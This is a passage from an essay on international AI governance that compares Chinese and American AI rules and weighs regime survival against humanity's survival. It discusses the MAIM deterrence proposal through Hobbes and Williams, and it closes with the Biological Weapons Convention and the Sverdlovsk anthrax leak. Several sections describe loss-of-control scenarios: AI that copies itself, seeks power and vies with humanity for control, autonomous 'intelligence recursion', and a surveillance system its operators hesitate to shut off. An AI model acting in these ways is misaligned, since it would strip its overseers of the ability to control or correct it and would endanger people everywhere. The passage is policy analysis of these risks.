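The usual names for this kind of difference, "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", come from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent-neutral aim, such as the aim that no child should starve, is the same for everyone who holds it. An agent-relative aim depends on who holds it, so two parents who each want their own children not to starve have different aims, and they may fight over the food if there is only one loaf.

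Every government would lose from human extinction, whichever kind of aim it has, because the government would end too. But they would not all lose from the fall of one government. If the Chinese Communist Party lost power, its leaders might lose their freedom, their fortunes and the immunity that protects serving officials in foreign courts, while many other governments would not mind and some would welcome it.

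A government's domestic AI rules are better evidence of whom it wants to protect than its joint statements, because it has to enforce the rules on its own companies and bear the cost. Nearly all such rules protect the country's own residents first, as fire codes do, and that by itself does not show indifference to foreigners. The other things the rules protect, and the kinds of danger that lead to binding rules, are more informative.

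### Chinese rules on political security and loss of control

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Companies that offer it to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". Their systems must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment. The measures also forbid discrimination and protect privacy, but they contain no clause on AI that escapes human control. They don't apply to a laboratory that develops a system without offering it to the public.

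The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to treat threats to users and threats to the party as one subject. A later draft standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, covers the "basic safety requirements" for these services. Its American translators note that it mainly aims to prevent content the party finds objectionable, from bullying and hate speech to criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

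The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025, deals with much larger dangers. Its drafters thought AI might suddenly become far more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes their warning about AI "vying with humanity for control". They recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also wanted developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training.

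The 2024 version of China's framework had already mentioned self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website that the framework is meant to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Chinese officials also use "social stability" to mean the absence of protest, so his list combines the survival of the regime with that of the species. He did not say which should come first if they conflict.

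There is good reason to take the passages on loss of control seriously, because their talk of humanity's survival does not seem to be meant only for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, though it has an official English translation. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had also led quickly to technical standards, including some on labelling AI-generated content.

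But the framework is not binding, and it lists loss of control as one of nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The ban on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system therefore has legal force, while the advice on circuit breakers does not.

This is fairly strong evidence that the party puts its own security first, though timing explains part of the difference. In 2023, chatbots could already criticise the party, but a system that nobody could stop was still hypothetical. Regulators have since moved beyond politics. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

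Even "loss of control" may cover political dangers. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It offers a wider sense, in which a system no longer follows set rules or human wishes, and a narrower one, in which people can no longer manage it. Read literally, the wider sense includes a chatbot that breaks the censorship rules, even though anyone can switch it off.

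### The American order and the aim of leading the world

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no licensing scheme.

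Many ordinary people would benefit from the order, which aims to get better cyber defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it does not mention loss of control. Under its tests, an AI system that was bad at hacking but good at designing a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model.

The order's declared purposes include "global AI dominance". *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's accompanying fact sheet, states Trump's belief that America "must lead the world in AI". He had already withdrawn an earlier version of the order because of concern about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

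This aim is also agent-relative. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each government could truthfully say that it wants what the other wants, but only one country can lead, so this aim resembles the quarrel over Milan more than the wish to survive does.

Supporters of American leadership can reply that it is a means to an agent-neutral end, because the world will be safer if a democracy builds the most powerful systems first. This could be right, and people who believe it can be sincere. One way to test their sincerity is to ask whether they would be content for a more careful democracy to lead instead. Someone concerned only with humanity's safety would say yes, but that answer is incompatible with an order that aims at American dominance.

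The American rules differ from the other government's in that the June order does not treat criticism of the president as a danger. An order of July 2025 does restrict the political content of AI by barring the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", but it does not limit what citizens may ask or read. A president who loses an election also leaves office with the constitution still in force, so American law has less reason to equate the country's safety with the president's.

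American states have gone further on loss of control. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report cases in which a loss of control kills or injures someone. The White House has objected to what it calls an inconsistent and costly set of state AI laws, and Trump signed an order against them in December 2025. Americans have therefore done more about the danger than federal policy alone would suggest, but less than California's law alone would.

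### When a regime's survival and humanity's survival conflict

The rules suggest that each government has agent-relative aims as well as some concern about shared disaster. Which of these a government follows matters most when they conflict. In the table, the leaders of Belmark, the invented one-party state, are assumed to care only about staying in power.

| Scenario | Survival of Belmark's regime | Human survival | The leaders' choice |
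|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway AI escapes everyone's control | In danger | In danger | Support limits |
| Belmark builds an AI surveillance system | Safer | Probably in more danger | Build it |
| Foreign inspectors enter Belmark's laboratories | In more danger, because they may learn its secrets | Safer | Usually refuse |

These leaders support a pact against runaway AI because it suits them. Observers could easily mistake that support for concern about humanity, unless they also considered how the same leaders would act in the other two scenarios.

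Surveillance could increase the general danger. Police give AI companies money and data, which may speed up the development of more powerful systems. A regime that relies on an AI system to prevent an uprising may also hesitate to switch it off when it misbehaves.

Inspections have the opposite effect. Suppose that over ten years Belmark's regime has a 3 per cent chance of being destroyed in an AI catastrophe and a 4 per cent chance of losing power for ordinary political reasons. Inspectors would cut the chance of a catastrophe to 1 per cent. But they would also see how Belmark spies on its citizens and which of its major projects have failed, and leaks would raise the chance of losing power to 8 per cent. If the two dangers are independent, the regime's total risk rises from about 7 to about 9 per cent. The leaders therefore refuse inspections that would have cut the risk to humanity by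 two-thirds.

Suppose the leaders also cared somewhat about everyone else. Inspections add two percentage points to the leaders' own risk and subtract two from everyone else's, so the leaders would accept them if they thought everyone else's deaths were at least as bad as losing power themselves. Most people would easily meet that standard, but leaders with purely agent-relative aims would not.

Another practical remedy, which doesn't require better motives, is to limit inspectors to counting chips and measuring electricity use. They would then learn much less about Belmark's politics, so the chance of an ordinary fall might rise only to 5 per cent. That would bring the total to 6 per cent, and even selfish leaders would agree.

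Some Chinese resistance to outside scrutiny is about who sets the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argues that China would not accept reviews of its technology on terms set by Washington alone. She supports exchanges on incident reports and model testing methods if they are reciprocal. A government with nothing to hide could hold the same position. The United States would also be wary of outside reviewers, since the June order aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

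### How unrest and facial recognition feed each other

The evidence on how AI surveillance helps a regime is unusually good. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, then searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

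When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, with a larger share of them in desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI could also have the most protests even if the AI reduced them. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police budgets. They had a computer select the conditions that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

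A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by at least half. Facial recognition that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought made no clear difference. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because well-run local governments had both more technology and fewer protests.

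The companies benefited as well. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression had helped to fund innovation, which in turn made repression more effective.

The evidence that police AI reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. In some versions of the analysis, the reduction is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Local protests are also far less serious than a revolution, and Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They add that democracies can have a similar cycle, as when American military research helped to create the internet.

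The study supports the claim that surveillance can strengthen a regime and its AI industry together, but it does not measure catastrophic risk. A face-matching program will not escape human control, so the danger depends on what systems the same companies build next and how much authority the police give those systems.

### Whether the two publics share the fear

Ordinary people have no regime to protect, so the publics of rival states might share a fear of catastrophe more fully than their governments do. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. A 2024 Ipsos poll of many countries found that 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

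The Chinese may still fear catastrophe despite these poll results. Someone can like AI products and still fear where the technology is going, and Ipsos's Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Both polls also predate the Hugging Face breach of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

Even a current poll that asked YouGov's question in both countries would not show whether people feared for their own families or for everyone. A pollster could find out by asking whether they would accept a slightly greater danger to their own country to spare a rival a much greater one. If people in both countries said they would, that would be evidence of thin survival morality, at least among the public.

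### Rulers who fear losing power

Defenders of survival pacts can reply that rulers' motives matter less than this analysis suggests. A ruler who most fears losing power has strong reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer make this point about China, where AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. An authoritarian party may even act sooner than an elected government, because it already distrusts any powerful organisation outside its command. China's compulsory registration and testing system began as a way to protect censorship, but officials could also use it to look for dangerous capabilities.

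This is a strong reply, but it does not address the danger to people whom a ruler could harm with a perfectly obedient system. As Hart said of slave-owning societies, rules can protect the powerful from one another without protecting anyone else.

The reply also assumes that the ruler feels fairly secure. Suppose Belmark's security service offers its leaders an untested AI system that can detect plots but has a 5 per cent chance of getting loose and destroying everyone. In a calm year the leaders have a 3 per cent chance of losing power, which the system would cut to 1 per cent. Using it would raise their total risk from 3 to 6 per cent, so they turn it down.

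In a year of strikes and mutinies, the leaders' chance of losing power might be 40 per cent, and the system would cut it to 15. Their total risk would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, so they would switch it on, although the danger to everyone else is the same as in the calm year. A foreign government that tries to bring them down at that moment also weakens their reason to leave the system off.

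## The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: Hobbes on fear and peace

One well-known American proposal relies on threats to keep governments away from dangerous AI, although foreign threats can also push a frightened government towards it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power will not bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

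In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. It becomes a survival pact if the rivals agree on what they will not build. Either way, it depends only on the rivals' fear, not on shared values or belief in each other's promises, so it is a good test of Hobbes's claim that fear can lead people to peace.

### How the threat is meant to work

The argument starts with the threat to Belmark, the invented one-party state, if democratic Arvia is first to build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. If Arvia controls the system, it may soon have weapons that defeat Belmark's nuclear deterrent. If Arvia can't control it, the system endangers everyone, including Belmark. Belmark therefore has reason to stop the project before Arvia finishes it. Arvia can foresee this, so it has little reason to start a project that Belmark will wreck. Belmark has little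 reason to start one either, because Arvia would have the same reason to stop it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with full autonomy. They consider this the most plausible route to a decisive lead, and also a plausible way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work.

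Belmark has to notice a recursion in time, be able to disrupt it and be willing to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja are fairly confident that all three conditions hold. They write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They think that today's projects are too big to hide easily and that most laboratories guard them poorly. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology.

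Despite its name, MAIM relies on a state acting before its rival's project succeeds, rather than on retaliating after an attack as in mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The prospect of losing the project is the deterrent, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's objection that retaliation and attribution would be less reliable than in the nuclear case.

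To keep governments from attacking whenever they feel nervous, the proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe responses, talks about red lines, and inspections that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. It also advises states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. The hope is that these measures will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

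### Whether anyone would hold back, or strike

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research institute RAND, raised the question of why a state like Arvia would halt its programme. As Hendrycks and Khoja report, the RAND researchers pointed out that a state which halts loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged.

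Suppose Arvia must spend 5 units on a bid for superintelligence that would bring it 40 if it worked, and Belmark would stop the bid 80 per cent of the time. Arvia's expected gain is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is more than 5, so it goes ahead. Now suppose a sabotaged Arvia would lose a further 4, because Belmark would also move up its ladder of responses. The expected cost rises to 5 + (0.8 × 4) = 8.2, which is more than 8, so Arvia stays out. Hendrycks and Khoja give roughly this answer, adding that a determined rival would also have to spend heavily on protection. But deterrence then depends on the later steps of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

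Belmark may not be willing to take those steps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. Suppose a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would ruin Belmark. Belmark waits if it sees a 4 per cent chance that Arvia's project will ruin it just as badly, but strikes if it puts that chance at 30 per cent. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when there is still time to talk, and most believable when both governments are badly frightened.

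It is also unclear how Belmark would arrive at 4 or 30 per cent. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Belmark could therefore miss a recursion or attack an ordinary project by mistake.

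The red line itself is unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI assists people, but a laboratory can move gradually from assisted research to a recursion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because coding agents already do so much AI engineering. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

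Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. This is a fair point about attacks, since everyone recognises a national blackout. It is less convincing for research inside a closed building, where Arvia may sincerely believe that it is nowhere near the line. They add that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has publicly promised to act may feel obliged to do so on poor evidence.

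### Why the rivals have to stay vulnerable

MAIM's advice against heavy protection runs against a lesson of the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the up-front cost. The attacker gains only if the value of success is greater than

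(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D = 100 and I = 2, success must be worth more than 104 if the strike has an even chance of working, and more than 920 if the chance is one in ten. Submarines and hardened silos lower π, which makes waiting safer for both sides.

The same paper argues that a race for human-level AI has no equivalent. It assumes that a leader who controls the new system dominates everyone, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the leader loses control, the follower is ruined too. MAIM is meant to fill this gap by having rivals attack before the race ends, but this requires each side's project to remain easy to attack.

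In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Two RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommend resilience instead in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, they want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. A state that can withstand an attack has less reason to panic, but it may also be freer to build whatever it likes, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

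The threat may be unnecessary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an argument that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only a penalty will stop it. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

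If they are right, inspections will do more good than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Much depends on what the leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who takes that literally would rather race even if China stopped, so he is not in a trust dilemma.

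### Hobbes's route from fear to peace

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 near the end of the English civil wars, Hobbes starts from equality, observing that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Hart later used much the same fact to explain why people would accept a compromise. Hobbes first concludes, more gloomily, that people of equal ability have equal hopes, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each also fears attack, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first. Even someone who would be content with little has to seek more power, because the neighbours may not be.

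MAIM depends on an equality of this kind. A state that is behind in AI may still be able to wreck the leader's project, just as the weakest person can kill the strongest.

Hobbes argues that people without a common power to keep them in awe are at war. For him, war includes a known readiness to fight as well as the fighting itself, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By this definition, two states under MAIM are at war even if neither ever interferes with the other's computers.

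The fear of death also inclines people toward peace, as do the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one. Through reason, people can then find terms of peace, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first, in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, is to seek peace where there is hope of it and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is that a person should give up the right to all things when others will do so too, and accept only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Chapter 15 adds that people should keep their covenants, which are agreements that at least one party is to carry out later.

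When nobody can enforce a covenant, the party who performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable new suspicion cancels the agreement. Hobbes concludes in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and that people must set up a sovereign strong enough to protect them all.

MAIM gives states ways to punish each other but no sovereign above them, so each state both judges whether its rival has crossed the line and carries out the punishment. It also tries to keep the peace through the urge to strike first, which Hobbes counted among the causes of war. Critics worry that the arrangement is unstable, which would not have surprised him.

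### Why Hobbes left sovereigns without a sovereign

Hobbes did not call for a world government, although he wrote that kings are always in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. According to *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, this was one of his three examples of a real state of nature, alongside civil war and the way he believed some peoples in America lived. But he thought the state of nature does much less harm between kings than between individuals, because kings' forts and armies protect their subjects' work.

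This holds only while borders protect the people inside them. Gauthier, in an appendix to *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), argued that nuclear weapons were making the great powers equal in the way that Hobbes thought individuals were. An AI system that nobody controls would be worse than nuclear weapons in one respect, because no army can keep it on the other side of a border. Hobbes would then lose his reason for tolerating the state of nature between sovereigns, and his argument seems to lead to a common power over them. No nuclear state is likely to accept such a power soon, so a defender of MAIM can fairly say that threats are the best available substitute.

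### Whether a promise made from fear can bind

Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear can be binding, so a treaty could bind Arvia even if threats led it to sign. He held that someone who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it unless the civil law releases him. Likewise, a weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it until some new and just cause of fear arises. The cause has to be new because the prince already knew about the old one when he agreed. On this view, Arvia can't leave the treaty because of Belmark's original threats, but it can leave if it finds good evidence that Belmark has begun a secret recursion.

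Modern law is less accepting of treaties made under threat. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A threat to bomb laboratories could well qualify, but lawyers would argue about whether a threat to disrupt their software would. The states that most need a treaty to settle a MAIM standoff might therefore sign one that a court could later set aside.

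Hobbes held that nobody can be bound by a promise not to defend himself against force, an exception that could cause trouble for MAIM. He was thinking of people's lives and bodies, not data centres, but a government that believes its survival depends on its AI project may refuse on similar grounds to leave the project exposed.

### Duties or advice about staying alive

Scholars have argued for almost a century about what Hobbes meant by "bind". At the end of chapter 15, he writes that people call the dictates of reason laws, "but improperly". He says they are conclusions about what helps people preserve themselves, whereas a law, strictly speaking, is the command of someone with the right to command. He adds that they are properly laws if considered as the word of God.

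A. E. Taylor, in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* (1938), took the second remark seriously. He separated Hobbes's ethics from his selfish view of human psychology and found a strict theory of duty, in some ways like Kant's. Hobbes says, for example, that the laws of nature always bind in conscience, and that someone who does the right act with the contrary intention still breaks them. This would be odd if the laws were only advice on staying alive, since such advice works equally well whatever the motive.

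Howard Warrender developed the case in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1957). He argued that the sovereign can't be the source of all obligation, because the covenant that creates the sovereign must already bind the people who make it. On his reading, the duty rests on God's command, and a person's safety is only a condition that must hold before the duty applies in practice.

Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan*, and Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), read Hobbes's laws of nature as rules of prudence. For Hampton they work somewhat like a doctor's instructions, which a patient has reason to follow because they want to live. This reading fits Hobbes's word "conclusions" and his claim that everyone's voluntary acts aim at some good to themselves, but it fits less well with his remarks about conscience.

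| Situation | If the laws are duties | If they are rules of prudence |
|---|---|---|
| Threats alone hold Arvia back | Arvia should also try to reach a peace | Arvia should try if peace would serve it |
| Arvia signs, and Belmark complies | Arvia must comply | Arvia has reason to comply while that serves it |
| Arvia finds a safe way to cheat | It must still comply | Its reason may lapse |
| Belmark starts to cheat | Arvia may defend itself but must stay willing to make peace | Arvia may defend itself |

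MAIM in its simplest form needs only the prudential reading. It can therefore work between cynical governments, but it fails as soon as one of them decides that a bid for AI dominance is worth the risk. Hobbes knew of this problem, and had a character he called the Foole argue for breaking promises when keeping them brings no benefit. The duty reading gives states more reason for restraint, but less than it first appears to. Even Taylor and Warrender allow a state to protect itself where there is no security, and before states make a covenant they have no promise to keep, only the duty to seek peace.

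The duty reading also has trouble with unbelievers. Hobbes says that people who don't believe in a God who governs the world are God's enemies, not his subjects. If God's command creates the duty, it is hard to see how the duty could bind them, and Taylor and Warrender both rely on that command. The Chinese Communist Party requires its members to be atheists. So the reading that finds the strongest duties in Hobbes may not give Washington and Beijing any duty in common, while the prudential reading at least applies to anyone who wants to live.

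On either reading, MAIM has one advantage over nuclear retaliation under another of Hobbes's laws, which forbids revenge that serves no future good. A state that has already suffered a devastating attack gains little by destroying the attacker's cities, whereas stopping a dangerous project can prevent future harm. That purpose doesn't justify every means, and a strike that risks nuclear war over a doubtful report is hard to describe as seeking peace.

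### Williams on why order is not enough

Hobbes thought, very roughly, that a power able to keep order needs no further title to rule. The English philosopher Bernard Williams accepted Hobbes's starting point in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He identified the "first" political question as how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. Until people have some answer to it, they can't settle or even raise any other political question, and they have to keep answering it as circumstances change. Williams had more respect than Rawls for a modus vivendi, and remarked that people who enjoy one are already lucky.

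But Williams denied that order is sufficient for legitimacy. Politics is supposed to replace a situation in which some people terrorise others, so a state that rules by terror has become part of the problem. It must be able to explain to each person it claims to rule how its power differs from the danger it removes. Successful domination is not an explanation, because might does not imply right. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

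He illustrated it with the Helots, the people ancient Sparta enslaved. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office. Sparta claimed no authority over them, so their revolts were simply attempts to fight back. But a state that calls people its subjects and tells them resistance is wrong owes them a justification, and it fails to give one if it leaves them without protection.

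Williams added that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced it by coercion. He thought that in the modern world only liberal states generally meet the demand, because people no longer believe the old stories that justified hierarchy. He allowed, though, that some non-liberal states might still be legitimate. His critics say that he smuggled moral claims into a theory meant to do without a prior morality. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, argues that they have misread the demand. Williams himself held that the demand is inherent in the idea of politics, as opposed to war.

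### What a threatening state owes its rival

Williams was writing about a state and the people it claims to rule, and Arvia is not Belmark's subject. If Belmark only threatens Arvia, and expects it to resist if it can, the two are enemies. Belmark then owes Arvia no justification of the kind Williams had in mind, but it gains no authority over Arvia. The arrangement may keep both populations alive for decades without giving anyone a right to make rules.

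Hendrycks and Khoja go further. They argue that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war, that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence, and that international norms should come to permit it. If Belmark adopted these views, it would be telling Arvia that building the system is wrong, and perhaps that shielding it is wrong too. This is a claim about right, so we can reasonably extend Williams's demand to it.

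Rehman and colleagues object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total power, and that the threat only preserves a balance. This justification is respectable only if Belmark accepts the same limit on its own laboratories and does not continue its own project under tighter security.

Countries that can neither build such systems nor sabotage them are harder to satisfy. They would suffer in a war between Arvia and Belmark, and nobody has asked them where the red line should be. They might accept the arrangement as better than an unrestrained race, but the two powers would have to offer them some protection.

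Handing the threat to an impartial enforcer raises the question of who the enforcer would answer to. In his introduction to the book, Geoffrey Hawthorn recalls that Williams asked this in a lecture on humanitarian intervention, where he imagined an organisation with wise leaders, unlimited money from billionaires and enough force to face down any state. If it answered to governments, their rivalry would return, while answering to "the moral consciousness of humankind" would mean answering to nobody in particular.

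Belmark's own people can also make this demand. Their government protects them from one thing they fear by deterring Arvia, but they may also fear the government's police.

A treaty that grew out of MAIM could therefore bind a state without being legitimate. Hobbes would hold Arvia to a promise made from fear of Belmark, while Williams would not count that promise as acceptance of Belmark's right to enforce it. Their verdicts would differ less if Arvia also signed because it feared a system that nobody could control. Belmark did not create that fear by threatening anyone, so acceptance based on it can count.

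## The Biological Weapons Convention: promises that self-interest may break

Hobbes thought a promise made from fear could bind, but a government may still break one if nobody is likely to find out. The Soviet Union did this under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, this was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states.

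The Convention is a survival pact written partly in moral language. In its preamble, the members say they are acting "for the sake of all mankind" and that using germs as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". But the Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Any member can also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

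President Richard Nixon renounced the United States' biological weapons in November 1969, and the armed forces then destroyed the stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. This was a good cover because the Convention allows vaccine research, which needs many of the same germs and machines as weapons work.

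### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When reports reached the West, American analysts looked again at that spring's satellite images and intercepted signals. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. This evidence was consistent with an accident but did not prove one.

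Soviet doctors defended the meat story in detail. Two of them visited the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had asked for years to investigate, and several colleagues found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence. They couldn't get into the city until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation.

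Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes that began on 2 April next to Compound 19. The wind blew along the strip on 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19.

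Kanatjan Alibekov, once second-in-command of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. A government that cheats by running a secret weapons programme may endanger its own people first.

### What Russia admitted and what Moscow had believed

In May 1992 the press quoted Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. The head of his own disarmament committee then publicly doubted that explanation. But that same year Russia declared to the UN that the weapons programme had existed and had ended in March 1992. The Soviet Union and then Russia had therefore been breaking the Convention for the first 17 years it was in force.

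Many of the people who ran the programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibekov, who moved to the United States and shortened his name to Ken Alibek, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged the mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret germ-weapons programme.

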